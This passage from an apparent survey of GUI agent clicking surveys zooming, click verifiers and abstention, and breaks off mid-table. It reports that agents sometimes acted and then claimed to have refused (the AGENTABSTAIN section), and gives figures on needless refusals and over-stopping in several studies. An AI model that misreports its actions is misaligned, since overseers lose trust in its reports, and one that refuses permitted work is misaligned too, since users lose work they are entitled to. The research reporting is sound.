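The model gives its second answer in the crop's own coordinates, and ordinary code has to convert it. For a model that answers on a grid from 0 to 1,000, the horizontal position is

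screen x = left edge of the crop + (answer ÷ 1,000) × width of the crop

The vertical position works the same way, using the top edge and the height.

Suppose the agent's first click is at pixel (1833, 540), just inside Delete. For a 24-pixel target, Wang and colleagues' rule gives a crop 384 pixels square, magnified four times. Centred on the click, the crop would run from pixel 1641 to 2025 across, but the screen ends at 1920. The program shifts the crop left to cover 1536 to 1920 across and 348 to 732 down. If the model then outputs (719, 500), the click lands at x = 1536 + 0.719 × 384 = 1812 and y = 348 + 0.5 × 384 = 540, the centre of Archive.

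The conversion has to use the crop's edge after the shift. With the original edge of 1641, the same answer would put the click at pixel 1917, which is 105 pixels too far right.

A crop also makes small numerical errors less harmful. On the full screen, answering 955 instead of 944 moves the click 21 pixels, from Archive onto Delete. In the crop, the same error of 11 grid steps moves the click only 4 pixels, so it stays on Archive.

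### Zooming in every time

The simplest methods zoom in on every instruction. *DiMo-GUI* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) crops a region half the size of the image around the first prediction, predicts again, and repeats up to seven times. It searches for text and icons separately, then has the model choose between the two candidates. This raised OS-Atlas-7B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 18.9% to 49.7%. Most of the gain came from zooming, which reached 45.7% without the separate searches.

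DiMo-GUI stops zooming when the click moves by less than a sixth of the image's diagonal between one view and the next. On the mail list's screen, that threshold is 367 pixels for the first crop, so a jump from Archive to Delete, 32 pixels away, would count as a settled answer. The method also can't go back to a wider view, so if the first crop leaves out the target, every later crop will too. Wu and colleagues name this as a limitation.

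In *Zoom in, Click out*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2025) try to avoid zooming in from a bad starting point. Their method, ZoomClick, predicts a click on the whole screen and on each of its four quarters. If the quarter-screen click closest to the full-screen click is within a set distance of it, ZoomClick starts from that quarter-screen click. Otherwise it starts from the full-screen click. It then shrinks the view by a fixed ratio around each new prediction, stopping at a minimum view size or after a set number of steps. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the comparison with the quarters raised accuracy at the second step from 67.2% to 71.3%.

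A minimum crop size preserves context, and the best minimum depends on the model. Qwen3-VL-32B, a general model, scored 65.2% with no minimum and 72.3% when crops were at least 1,024 pixels wide and high. UI-Venus-7B, which specializes in interfaces, did best with a minimum of 384 pixels and lost about two points at 1,024. Jiang and colleagues suggest that general models rely more on the surroundings, while specialized models recognize icons better in small crops.

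On ScreenSpot-v2, the evidence on zooming every time is mixed. Tang and colleagues found that DiMo-GUI lowered accuracy from 81.84% to 77.20%. Wu and colleagues had reported that the same method raised accuracy from 82.5% to 85.7% for OS-Atlas-7B and from 87.6% to 89.2% for UGround-V1-7B. Different models or settings could explain the conflict.

Crop size probably explains some of the variation between methods. Wang and colleagues tested two fixed crops on ScreenSpot-v2 with Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 92.1% without zooming. A window of 1288 by 728 pixels left accuracy almost unchanged at 91.9%, while a window of 540 by 540 pixels lowered it to 89.3%. The smaller window also magnified the targets more, but they were already large enough to read, so the drop more likely came from the loss of context.

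### Zooming in only on small targets

*AdaZoom-GUI* (Pei, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids unnecessary crops by zooming in only when the target appears small. It trains a small model to predict both a click and a box around the target. If one side of the box is below a small threshold and the other is below a larger one, the program zooms in around the click. Otherwise it uses the first answer.

On ScreenSpot-v2, the model's accuracy was 94.3% without zooming, 91.6% when it always zoomed and 94.5% when it zoomed only on small boxes. Over 1,272 instructions, always zooming lost about 34 correct clicks compared with not zooming, while zooming only on small boxes gained two or three. On ScreenSpot-Pro, zooming only on small boxes raised accuracy from 61.6% to 70.6%.

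Pei and colleagues also had a much larger model rewrite each instruction to describe the target more clearly. This alone raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro to 69.7%, almost as much as zooming did, and combining the two raised it to 76.8%. The clicking model evidently missed many targets because it misinterpreted the instruction, which zooming in may not fix.

A rule based on target size ignores how uncertain the model is. It would zoom in on every Archive icon in the mail list, including those the model would have clicked correctly, and it would never zoom in on a large "Pay now" button, even if the model was uncertain whether to click that button or another.

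### Zooming in only when the model is unsure

UI-Zoomer, by Tang and colleagues, instead uses uncertainty to decide when to zoom. It randomly samples eight boxes from the model, then adds the average overlap between pairs of boxes (their shared area divided by the total area the two cover) to the average token confidence over the whole answer. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the program clicks the centre of the box that the most other boxes support. Otherwise it zooms in and asks the model once more, without random sampling.

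Suppose five of the eight boxes fit Archive exactly and three fit Delete. Of the 28 pairs, 13 match perfectly and the rest don't overlap, so the average overlap is 13/28, or 0.46. Tang and colleagues used a threshold of 1.0 for UI-Venus-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro. At that setting, any token confidence above 0.54 would make the program click Archive without zooming in. Confidence averaged over a whole answer is often much higher. If five boxes fit Delete and three fit Archive, the same confidence would make the program click Delete.

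When UI-Zoomer does zoom in, it sizes the crop in four steps:

1. Discard the two boxes farthest from the median centre.
2. Calculate the variance of the remaining six centres, which grows as the samples disagree.
3. Add the average square of a quarter of the box's side, so that a larger element gets a larger crop.
4. Take the square root, multiply it by a scale factor to get the distance from the crop's centre to its edge, and make the crop square and at least 512 pixels wide.

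In the five-to-three split, five of the six remaining boxes are on Archive and one is on Delete. Their horizontal centres have a variance of 142, and the size term adds 6² = 36. The square root of the sum is 13.3 pixels, which would give a crop 67 pixels wide with the published scale factor of 2.5, so the program uses its minimum of 512. Disagreement affects the crop width only when the square root exceeds about 102 pixels, so doubt between two neighbouring icons always gets a 512-pixel crop.

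The table shows results for UI-Venus-7B with UI-Zoomer and with ZoomClick, which zooms in every time. The two groups measured slightly different starting scores.

| Benchmark | UI-Zoomer | ZoomClick |
|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 94.0% → 94.9% | Not reported |
| UI-Vision | 24.4% → 33.7% | 25.1% → 34.0% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 50.0% → 61.8% | 50.3% → 65.7% |

Where most targets are tiny, zooming in every time worked at least as well as zooming in only when the model was uncertain. With the larger UI-Venus-72B on ScreenSpot-Pro, ZoomClick, which always zooms, scored 73.1%, while UI-Zoomer, which checks uncertainty first, scored 67.8%. ZoomClick also takes several steps instead of one, so its lead doesn't show that the uncertainty check is harmful. The check is more useful on easy screens. On ScreenSpot-v2, Tang and colleagues found that zooming in on nearly every instruction made accuracy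 lower than the plain model's, while a moderate uncertainty threshold improved it.

UI-Zoomer's ablations, which change or remove one part of the method at a time, suggest that the fine details matter less than the decision to crop. On ScreenSpot-Pro, its adaptive crop scored 61.80%, against 61.35% for a fixed crop at 0.3 of the screen's size, a difference of about seven clicks. A fixed crop at 0.8 scored 55.22%. Sizing the crop by disagreement alone gave 61.42%, and by box size alone 60.97%. Tang and colleagues tuned the threshold and scale factor separately for each model and benchmark, so differences this small may not carry over to new software.

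With a threshold of 1.0, UI-Zoomer scored 60.81% using only overlap to decide when to zoom in, and 61.10% using only token confidence. Under the published formula, neither overlap nor token confidence can exceed 1, so both versions should zoom in on every instruction. If they did, UI-Zoomer's uncertainty check added no more than one percentage point over always zooming in.

How the crop was handled at the screen's edge made a larger difference than either signal. Shifting the crop back inside the screen, as in the mail list example, gave 61.80%, compared with 60.25% for cutting off the part outside the screen and 58.47% for shrinking the crop.

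### What a closer look cannot repair

To test the most zooming could achieve, Wang and colleagues centred each crop on the true target, which a real agent couldn't do. Even then, Qwen3-VL-8B corrected only 287 of its 787 wrong clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro, and it missed 50 targets it had previously clicked correctly. In a separate test with enlarged crops around the model's own click, the target was in view in 52% of the remaining failures, but the model still picked another element.

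Similar icons are a common cause of failure. Tang and colleagues describe cases in which several icons in a dense layout look alike and the target is extremely small. Zooming in helps in these cases only if the sharper image shows a difference between the icons.

In the mail list, the Delete icons are identical, and only the row distinguishes one from another. Suppose the user asks the agent to delete a newsletter, and the first click lands correctly on the newsletter's Delete icon. If each row is 48 pixels high, the 384-pixel crop clearly shows eight Delete icons. But the crop starts at pixel 1536, and the senders' names are further left, so the model can no longer tell which row holds the newsletter. Zooming in may therefore lead it to move the click to the landlord's row and permanently delete the wrong email.

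Spreadsheets have the same problem, because a cell's column letter and row number lie outside any tight crop. In Wang and colleagues' tests, one model treated the target as a cell for 20 instructions, of which plain clicks hit 15 and the method with zooming hit 13. The other model did so for 23 instructions, of which plain clicks hit 17 and the method with zooming again hit 13. The numbers are small, but they fit the explanation.

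Cropping a strip as wide as the screen and two rows high could help in lists, because it would keep the sender's name in view. At four times its original size, the strip would measure 7680 by 384 pixels, or about 2.9 million in total, well within the 8.8 million that Wang and colleagues allow for one view. UI-Zoomer did 1.2 points better with square crops than without them, but that is an average across professional software and doesn't show how square crops do on lists of identical buttons.

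When the target isn't on the screen, a crop may make a wrong click look more plausible by removing the evidence that the target is missing.

### Models that choose when to zoom

*GUI-Eyes* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to decide when and how to crop or zoom, rather than follow a fixed rule. Part of the reward depends on how close the chosen region is to the target and how much the two overlap. A crop that narrowly misses therefore gets a higher reward than one on the wrong side of the screen, which gives the model more to learn from than a simple hit-or-miss reward would. Like HyperClick's confidence reward, this part of the reward doesn't depend on how much harm a wrong click would do.

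Learned zooming has not clearly beaten simple rules. Wang and colleagues list GUI-Spotlight, a model trained to narrow its focus, at 23.4% on UI-Vision, compared with 34.0% for UI-Venus-7B with ZoomClick. The two systems build on different models, so the gap may have little to do with how they zoom.

In later work, *PreView* (2026) trains a separate helper model to choose and enlarge the view, and an unchanged grounding model then makes a single prediction. *One Forward Beats Two* (2026) presents InnerZoom, which is meant to remove the need for a second pass through the model.

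Zooming is also available in released products. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation lists zoom as one of 17 actions that its Claude models can request, alongside clicking and typing. The developer's program responds to a zoom request by returning an image. In an earlier version, where developers had to switch zoom on, Anthropic described it as useful for small text and controls that are illegible at the default screenshot resolution, such as tab titles and button labels.

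Claude can send several actions in one response, but it receives the results only after the program has run those actions. If it sends a zoom and a click together, it chose the click before seeing the enlarged image. A developer who wants Claude to zoom in before every payment should therefore reject a click on "Pay now" unless Claude has already received a zoomed view of that area.

Cropping still helped a strong general model in 2026. Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady list a ScreenSpot-Pro score of 87.9% for GPT-5.5 with Fu and colleagues' cropping method, compared with 74.8% for a single plain click. GPT-6 Astra already scores above 92%, so zooming has far fewer errors to correct and could more easily introduce more than it fixes.

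### When the click moves

An agent that zooms in predicts the same target's location twice, and the distance between the two predictions is an uncertainty score. Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady found that for Indeed-UI-32B on ScreenSpot-Pro, this distance detected wrong zoomed clicks with an AUROC of 0.72, which is well above chance but below the best hidden-state probes on other models.

*GroundCascade* flags a click if zooming moves it by more than 1% of the screen's width or height. In the mail list, that is 19 pixels horizontally or about 11 vertically, so moving from the centre of Archive to the centre of Delete, or from one row to the next, would trigger the flag. The rule flagged 390 of the 1,581 clicks, and 40.3% of those were wrong. It caught 38 of the 42 clicks that zooming had changed from right to wrong. Flagged clicks go to a second model, and the full method raised accuracy from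 82.7% to 85.3%.

When zooming moves the click a long way near a dangerous control, the agent has good reason to stop, even though the zoomed click is more often the right one. Zooming could improve accuracy and still increase the expected loss if some of the 42 clicks it spoiled landed on controls like Delete.

Of the 1,191 clicks that stayed in nearly the same place after the agent zoomed in, 9.8% were wrong. That error rate is too high for deleting a letter, so an agent can't treat a click as safe just because zooming in didn't move it.

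## Can a second look at the proposed click catch the error?

After zooming in, the model has to find the same target again, and if it mistook one icon for another the first time, it can repeat the mistake. A verifier instead judges whether the proposed click, which a program marks on the screenshot, lies on the intended element. A model may be able to recognise that a marked icon is wrong even if it failed to find the right one.

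The benefit depends mostly on how many wrong clicks the verifier lets through. The table assumes that it accepts 95% of correct clicks.

| Clicks correct before the check | Wrong clicks accepted | Accepted clicks that are correct | Stopped per 100 clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 96.6% | 7 wrong, 4.5 correct |
| 90% | 80% | 91.4% | 2 wrong, 4.5 correct |
| 99% | 30% | 99.7% | 0.7 wrong, 5 correct |

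In the second row, the verifier is barely better than no check. In the third row, it works well, but about seven of every eight clicks it stops are correct. As agents become more accurate, a verifier of fixed quality produces mostly false alarms.

### Marking the click and asking the same model

Wang and colleagues built AdaGround, a pipeline in which a Qwen3-VL model checks its own clicks without additional training. On the mail list screen, AdaGround cuts out a 512-pixel square around the proposed click, doubles its width and height, and draws a red circle at the click. It then prompts the model to say whether the circle is on the element the instruction refers to. The score is the probability of "Yes" as the first word, divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

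This score controls most of the pipeline:

1. The model zooms in up to twice, aiming for a view in which the target spans three visual tokens. A zoomed click replaces the previous one only if its score is at least as high.
2. Separately, the model makes a click on the whole screen and repeats it in a fixed crop of 1288 by 728 pixels, also at double width and height.
3. If the two resulting clicks are within 14 pixels of each other, the program keeps the first. Otherwise it scores each one on its own marked picture and keeps the higher.
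4. If the winner scores below 0.99, the program draws a red X over it, tells the model that this location was wrong, and has it search the whole screen again. The new click must score strictly higher to replace the old one.
5. The model also judges whether the screen contains any element that fits the instruction. If the average of this probability and the click's score is below 0.03, the agent abstains.

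Suppose the adaptive zoom ends on the centre of Archive and the fixed crop on the centre of Delete. The clicks are 32 pixels apart, so the program scores both. If Archive gets 0.98 and Delete gets 0.40, the program picks Archive. But 0.98 is below the 0.99 threshold, so the program crosses Archive out and searches again. It replaces Archive only with a click that scores above 0.98.

The check is less clear for a click at pixel 1833, just inside Delete. The circle's radius is about 12.5 pixels on the original screen, so it would run from 1820 to 1845, covering the edge of Archive, the gap and half of Delete. The model would have to guess which icon the circle is "on". Step 3 has a similar weakness because it counts clicks at pixels 1822 and 1833 as the same answer, although one archives the letter and the other deletes it. A small mark at the exact click point and a grouping distance smaller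 than the gap between controls would suit this screen better.

### What the checks add to zooming

AdaGround raised OSWorld-G accuracy from 64.7% to 76.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 71.8% to 79.3% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The ablation shows how much of this gain came from checking.

| Version | OSWorld-G, 8B | OSWorld-G, 32B | ScreenSpot-Pro, 8B | ScreenSpot-Pro, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
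| One plain click | 64.7% | 71.8% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| Fixed crop, no verifier | 70.7% | 77.1% | 63.5% | 73.9% |
| Adaptive zoom, with verifier | 72.7% | 76.6% | 59.6% | 72.4% |
| Verifier chooses between the two | 73.6% | 76.8% | 65.6% | 75.6% |
| Second search added | 73.2% | 77.0% | 66.2% | 76.0% |
| Spreadsheet step added | 73.6% | 77.8% | 66.2% | 75.9% |
| Abstention added | 76.1% | 79.3% | Not used | Not used |

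A fixed crop with no verifier produces more than half of the total gain in every column. On OSWorld-G, abstention then adds more than choosing between zooms does. The spreadsheet step locates a cell's column and row headers separately and clicks where they meet, but returning the plain click for those instructions worked equally well.

On ScreenSpot-Pro, the smaller model's two zoom methods were right in 59.6% and 63.5% of cases, and at least one was right in 68.9%. Both were wrong in the remaining 31.1%, so even a perfect verifier choosing between them could not have corrected those cases. The real verifier reached 65.6%, which is about 39% of the possible gain over the better method.

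The verifier picked the right click in 177 of the 227 pairs (78%) where exactly one click was right. Always taking the fixed crop's click would have been right 63% of the time. The larger model picked correctly in 126 of 174 such pairs (72%). On OSWorld-G, however, it picked correctly in only 11 of 24, which is no better than chance.

A very high score is also weak evidence of safety. In 28.5% of the smaller model's comparisons, the two scores were equal to four decimal places, and most of these ties were at 1.0000. Many may be harmless, since two clicks can land on different parts of the same wide button. In 56 of the ties, only one click was right, and the program chose it 28 times. The program breaks ties with a fixed rule that favours the adaptive zoom, and it would use the same rule if one click were on Archive and the other on Delete.

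The second search helped slightly on ScreenSpot-Pro, but on ScreenSpot-v2 it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.6 points because it changed more correct clicks to wrong ones than wrong clicks to correct ones. Leaving out the red X and the note did not significantly change accuracy, so the benefit on ScreenSpot-Pro probably came from making another attempt, not from telling the model where it had gone wrong.

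AdaGround is designed so that the score never falls as it moves from one candidate to the next. The final click can have the highest score of up to five candidates, so a developer should calibrate the score on the pipeline's final clicks, as with retries.

### Abstaining when the target is missing

Wang and colleagues' abstention rule requires both signals to be low because either can be low by mistake. The model can overlook a tiny element when it looks at the whole screen, and it can reject a correct click when it looks at the marked crop.

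Of the 54 OSWorld-G instructions with no target on the screen, the smaller model abstained on 15 (27.8%) and the larger on 8 (14.8%). With a plain click, neither got credit for any of them. That zero slightly understates the larger model's performance, because on 12 of the 54 it wrote that the element was missing instead of giving a position. The scoring counted those replies as failures, even though an agent can't click without a position.

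On the 510 instructions with a target, the rule made the smaller model wrongly abstain four times (0.8%) and the larger model twice (0.4%). Only one of those six withheld clicks would have been correct. Wang and colleagues chose the 0.03 threshold using OSWorld-G itself, which could inflate the results. However, overall accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point for thresholds from 0.01 to 0.2.

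A more cautious rule would suit an agent that can delete things. When the larger model was asked only whether the target exists, with a threshold of 0.01, it abstained on 34 of the 54 missing targets and wrongly abstained on 19 of the 510 others. This rule prevented 26 more wrong clicks than the joint rule but added 17 needless stops. It would be clearly better if the harm from a wrong click were rated 100 and that from a needless question 2, as in the mail list. Most wrong clicks are less harmful than a permanent deletion, and OSWorld-G doesn't record which ones would be that harmful, so a developer would need to limit the stricter rule to dangerous controls.

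### When the checker shares the mistake

One objection to AdaGround is that the same model proposes and judges the click. If the model mistakes the bin icon for Archive when it looks for the target, it may make the same mistake when it checks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier biased towards a plausible but wrong element carries that bias into every decision it controls.

Tests with random wrong clicks can hide this problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measure Twice, Click Once*, found that ordinary vision-language models easily reject random points but struggle to reject wrong candidates proposed by a model, which tend to lie close to the target or on other working controls. The relevant acceptance rate in the first table is therefore the one for mistakes the agent actually makes, such as clicking Delete instead of the Archive button beside it.

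A second verifier helps only if its mistakes differ from the first one's. Suppose two verifiers each accept 95% of correct clicks and 30% of wrong ones, and 90% of clicks are correct before verification. If their errors are independent, 98.9% of the clicks that pass both are correct. If they always make the same decisions, the figure is 96.6%, the same as with one verifier.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) generalize this objection in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*, which studies robots that pick out objects from spoken or written requests. A mistake there might mean fetching disinfectant instead of hairspray. They argue that any uncertainty estimate a model produces about its own answer depends on the same parameters as the answer, and so has the same biases. This would apply to token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement among samples.

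Their alternative estimates the chance of error from the model's record on similar cases. It needs a set of labelled examples and the model's predictions for them. For each new request, separate, ready-made models retrieve examples with similar wording and images, giving closer matches more weight. A statistical model then uses the main model's results on those examples to estimate how likely the new prediction is to be right. It also reports two kinds of uncertainty, one that is high when the main model was often wrong on similar examples and another that is high when there are few similar examples.

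Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested this on photographs. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when correct predictions rank above wrong ones. The table shows their results on one test set from RefCOCO, a collection of photographs with descriptions of the objects in them.

| Score | Molmo | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with no uncertainty estimate | 69.5 | 80.0 |
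| Agreement among 5 altered copies of the image | 82.5 | 89.9 |
| Outside estimator | 80.9 | 86.0 |
| Outside estimator combined with the 5 copies | 88.3 | 92.3 |

The outside estimator did slightly worse than using five repeated answers, but it needs only one answer from the main model. Combining the two methods worked best, so the record of past cases evidently contains information that repeated answers don't provide.

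A model's own signals can help catch its errors, so the objection is too strong if it means they are useless. AdaGround's self-check picked the right click 78% of the time on ScreenSpot-Pro. The probes that Kumar and colleagues trained on hidden states also rely on the model's own parameters, and they were usually the best error detectors in the Argus benchmark. But those probes also used information from outside the model, because they were trained on clicks that people had labelled. It is more useful to distinguish checks by whether they draw on outside evidence of where the model tends to fail.

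A developer could build a similar record for clicks, but it would be of limited use in the mail list because every Archive icon looks the same. The most similar past cases might show that the model hits such icons 95% of the time, but not whether it has chosen the wrong row today. The estimator also depends on relevant examples. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues took the examples from a different dataset, performance didn't fall below that of the unaided model, but the large gains disappeared.

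A different model could also check the proposed click, but *ConClick* found that models often choose the same wrong element. Where the software provides an accessibility tree, looking up the control where the agent plans to click is a more independent check, because no model has to interpret the icon.

### Training a model to doubt its own click

*LookAgain* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) lets a model choose how many times to revise its click, up to a limit. The model first proposes a box around the target. A program marks the centre of the box with a red dot and ring and returns a 512-pixel-square crop around it. The model then proposes another box, confirms the current one or reports that the instruction can't be carried out on this screen.

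Without training, this loop clearly improved Gemini 3.1 Pro but made Qwen3-VL-8B worse, because the Qwen model changed correct answers into wrong ones. AdaGround improved the same Qwen model, also without training. One likely reason is that AdaGround accepts a new click only if it scores at least as high as the old one, whereas the untrained loop lets the model replace a good click with a worse one.

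Zhang, Meng and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL in two stages. In the first, it learned from examples in which Gemini 3.1 Pro used the loop and ended on the right element. They removed Gemini's wrong positions from the training signal but kept its reasoning about why a marked position was wrong. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for the correct final outcome. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model, LookAgain-8B, hit 74.7% of the OSWorld-G targets that were on the screen, up from 56.7%, and correctly refused 57.4% of the instructions whose target was missing.

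That is about twice AdaGround's refusal rate for a model of the same size, although the two groups worded the instructions differently. On ScreenSpot-Pro, AdaGround does better, scoring 66.2% to LookAgain-8B's 60.2%. LookAgain doesn't enlarge its crops, which may reduce its accuracy on tiny icons.

On ScreenSpot-Pro, where every target is present, models trained to answer in one step scored 55.7% without refusals and 47.6% when they also had to learn to refuse. Zhang, Meng and colleagues attribute the drop to wrongful refusals. By comparison, looking at a marked click before deciding seems to make it easier to learn when to refuse without losing good clicks.

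The training doesn't teach the model to be more cautious near dangerous controls. A wrong click and a wrongful refusal earn the same reward, so the model does best by clicking whenever its chance of hitting the target is higher than the chance that the target is missing. If it has a 50% chance of hitting the right Delete icon and there is a 30% chance that the letter isn't on the screen, clicking earns more reward on average. But when the deletion is permanent, an agent should stop even at much better odds than these.

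*Measure Twice, Click Once* instead trains one model as both proposer and critic. The proposer gives five candidate points in a single answer, a program draws them on the screenshot as numbered markers, and the critic ranks them. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-4B.

| Benchmark | Training | At least one of five correct | Top-ranked click correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | None | 41.2% | 29.3% |
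| ScreenSpot-Pro | Both roles | 59.8% | 56.4% |
| OSWorld-G | None | 51.1% | 32.8% |
| OSWorld-G | Both roles | 63.2% | 59.4% |

The model hits 46.4% of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro when it gives a single answer without a critic, and it did worse than that with an untrained critic. Training the critic raised how often it chose a correct candidate, when there was one, from 71% to about 94%.

Some of that improvement may come from easier choices, since any ranking is correct if all five candidates are on Archive. The training includes a reward for spreading the candidates out, but by the published formula it nearly reaches its maximum when the points vary by only two steps in each direction on the 1,000-step grid. In the mail list, that is about 4 pixels across and 2 down, so five points on one icon could get nearly the full reward. The critic would then get little training in telling Archive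 from Delete. *Measure Twice, Click Once* also notes that its markers can cover details of tiny elements, a problem AdaGround's circle also has with a 24-pixel icon.

### Checking before the action runs

Suh and colleagues use a verifier to protect automated workflows, in which a script repeats a task and calls a model only for decisions such as where to click. Before each action that could change something, the verifier receives the task, the line of code, an explanation of its purpose, the current state of the screen and a list of completed steps. It then answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether the action should run now. If the probability of "no" reaches a threshold, the program blocks the action and either repairs the script or hands over to an agent or a person.

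To choose the threshold, Suh and colleagues run the verifier without letting it block anything and record its scores on scripts with known outcomes. They then pick the lowest threshold that keeps interruptions of successful runs within a set limit. This threshold catches as many failures as the limit allows.

One test compared two verifiers at the same threshold by starting correct scripts from unexpected states, which produced 24 actions that the verifier should have blocked. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B missed 17 of them and wrongly interrupted at most 8.4% of correct runs in any setting. Qwen3.8-27B missed only 6 but wrongly interrupted between 9.4% and 25.0% of correct runs. With only 24 cases, Qwen3.8-27B's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 47%.

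These errors came from a changed starting state, not from misclicks. This verifier can't catch misclicks because it approves a click before the program has computed the coordinates. A check for misclicks has to run after the program computes the coordinates and before it sends the click.

Suh and colleagues also accept more missed errors in exchange for fewer interruptions, provided separate safeguards are in place. They describe one that confirms the user's intention before an irreversible action such as clicking "Pay now". The general verifier therefore does not replace payment confirmation.

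Another design choice by Suh and colleagues could make a click check more independent. When they review a finished run, one model describes what changed between screenshots without being told the task or the purpose of the step. They reason that a model can no longer distinguish a real save from an intended one once it has been told that the agent meant to save a file. A developer could apply the same idea before a click by asking a model to name the marked control without showing it the instruction. If it answers "Delete" when the instruction was to archive, the program should stop. Suh and colleagues didn't test this use, and a model that can't recognise the icon would still get it wrong.

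### Why a check after the click can be too late

Some agents check the result of each action instead. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (openJiuwen Team, 2026) describes an agent in which every click returns a success or failure mark and, if it succeeded, a new picture of the window. This lets the agent notice a mistake before later steps build on it. The agent also sends a click only if it can first bring the intended window to the front. It completed 93.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of multi-step desktop tasks.

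Suh and colleagues argue that a check before the next action can catch any error that a check after the previous action would have caught, but one step later. That delay is acceptable if the agent opened the wrong menu. If it has permanently deleted a landlord's letter or sent a payment, both checks come too late.

A screenshot taken after the click may not reveal the mistake. Archiving and deleting both remove an email from the inbox, so the inbox can look identical after either click. To tell them apart, the agent would have to look for a message such as "Email deleted" or check whether the email is in the archive. If the mail program offers an undo button for a few seconds, the agent has to check before the button disappears.

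## When should the agent decline to click or ask the user?

When a check stops a doubtful click, what the agent should do next depends on the reason for the doubt. Asking the user can help if it's unclear which letter they meant, but not if the model has identified which icon to click and can't tell where it is on the screen.

### Four reasons to stop

| Reason | Example in the mail list | What could resolve it |
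|---|---|---|
| The target is absent | The landlord's letter is further down, or a pop-up covers it | Scroll, search or close the pop-up, then report the letter missing if it doesn't appear |
| The instruction fits several elements | The landlord has sent two letters | Ask which one, giving dates and subjects |
| The screen contradicts the instruction | The user asks to archive the landlord's unread letter, but the only one there has been read | Stop and report the mismatch |
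| The location is uncertain | The agent wants Archive in the landlord's row, but its sampled clicks split between Archive and Delete | Look again or look up the control under the point, then show the user the marked click if doubt remains |

In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian sort the reasons for a pause into three gaps. A specification gap is a missing detail, such as which letter to archive, and the agent should ask for that specific detail. A verification gap is something about the current state that the agent can't confirm. The agent should make one limited check and hand over to a person if the check fails. An authority gap is a commitment or high-impact change that the user hasn't approved, and the agent should ask for approval.

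An uncertain click location fits best as a verification gap, although the proposal wasn't written for clicks. The proposal bases its pauses on what the operation requires, not on the model's confidence, which is a problem for clicks.

### How often do agents stop when they should?

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. The tasks in each pair differ by one change that makes it wrong to act, such as a missing detail, a conflicting constraint or a broken tool. An agent passes a pair only if it carries out the original task and refuses or asks on the altered one, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

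On average, the models passed 80.6% of the sound tasks and 59.1% of the altered ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed both tasks in 59.5% of pairs. Failures on sound tasks include botched attempts as well as needless refusals, so on average the models stopped needlessly on at most 19.4% of sound tasks.

The models were no more careful when a mistake would change something. They passed 58.5% of the altered tasks that involved making a change and 61.8% of those that only involved finding information. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have stopped, it acted and then claimed to have refused. Developers therefore have to check what the agent did as well as what it reported.

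*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on phone screenshots with two kinds of faulty instruction. Some contradict themselves, such as tapping Delete to save a file, and others don't match what is on the screen, such as tapping a red button when every button is blue. Five open models handled 75.8% of the feasible instructions correctly but stopped on only 6.9% of the faulty ones.

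Huang and colleagues' remedy, ConflictGuard, prompts the model to check whether the instruction makes sense and fits the screen. It also uses pairs of sound and faulty instructions to find the direction in which the model's hidden states shift when there is a conflict. If a new instruction's hidden state points far enough in that direction, ConflictGuard changes the hidden states by adding a vector that pushes the model towards ending the task.

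With ConflictGuard, the five models stopped on 58.6% of the faulty instructions, while their success on feasible ones fell to 73.2%. The method needs its conflict test, because Qwen3-VL-8B's success on feasible instructions fell from 70.8% to 46.2% when Huang and colleagues added the vector to every input. Closed models can use only the prompt, which raised the share of instructions GPT-5 stopped on from 4.4% to 50.6% for self-contradictory instructions and from 1.1% to 48.4% for those that contradicted the screen, with no loss on feasible ones. Conflicts that appear only after several steps are harder. On 50 such tasks, the full method raised Qwen3-VL-8B's success from 2% to 36%.

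Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, instead trained a phone agent to stop when the evidence for an action is missing. They altered ordinary steps by covering or painting over the element the step needed, or by replacing the instruction with one about a different app. The correct response to an altered step is to go back, return to the home screen or end the task. They trained their model, Faithful-Agent, on both altered and ordinary steps, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

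The starting model, Qwen3-VL-8B, failed to stop in 57.8% of the cases that called for it. Imitation learning reduced this to 17.9% but raised needless stopping from 5.2% to 10.4%. After reinforcement learning, the agent failed to stop in only 8.9% of cases, and needless stopping fell back to 5.2%. This is good evidence that an agent can learn to stop far more often when it should without becoming too cautious, at least on problems like those in its training.

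Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VeriOS*, trained an agent to ask the user questions. They collected 622 screenshots and labelled each as normal or as showing one of four problems: an abnormal screen, missing information, several valid choices or a sensitive action. The agent learned from each example twice, once to recognise the situation and write a question, and once to act on the user's answer. VeriOS-Agent asks for information and then continues by itself, whereas OS-Kairos hands over control when its confidence is low.

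Existing agents correctly identified the situation on 46.5% to 61.0% of screens, while the 7-billion-parameter VeriOS-Agent did so on 80.2% after imitation training. On screens with several valid choices, the 32-billion-parameter version chose the correct action 45.2% of the time, and no existing agent exceeded 23.8%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 187 screens, of which 42 showed several valid choices and only 14 were missing information, so the results for each type of problem are rough.

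The table compares the four studies. VeriOS-Agent succeeded on 69.5% of normal screens, where asking counts as a wrong action, so it asked needlessly on at most 30.5% of them.

| Study and system | Stopped or asked when it should | Stopped or asked needlessly |
|---|---|---|
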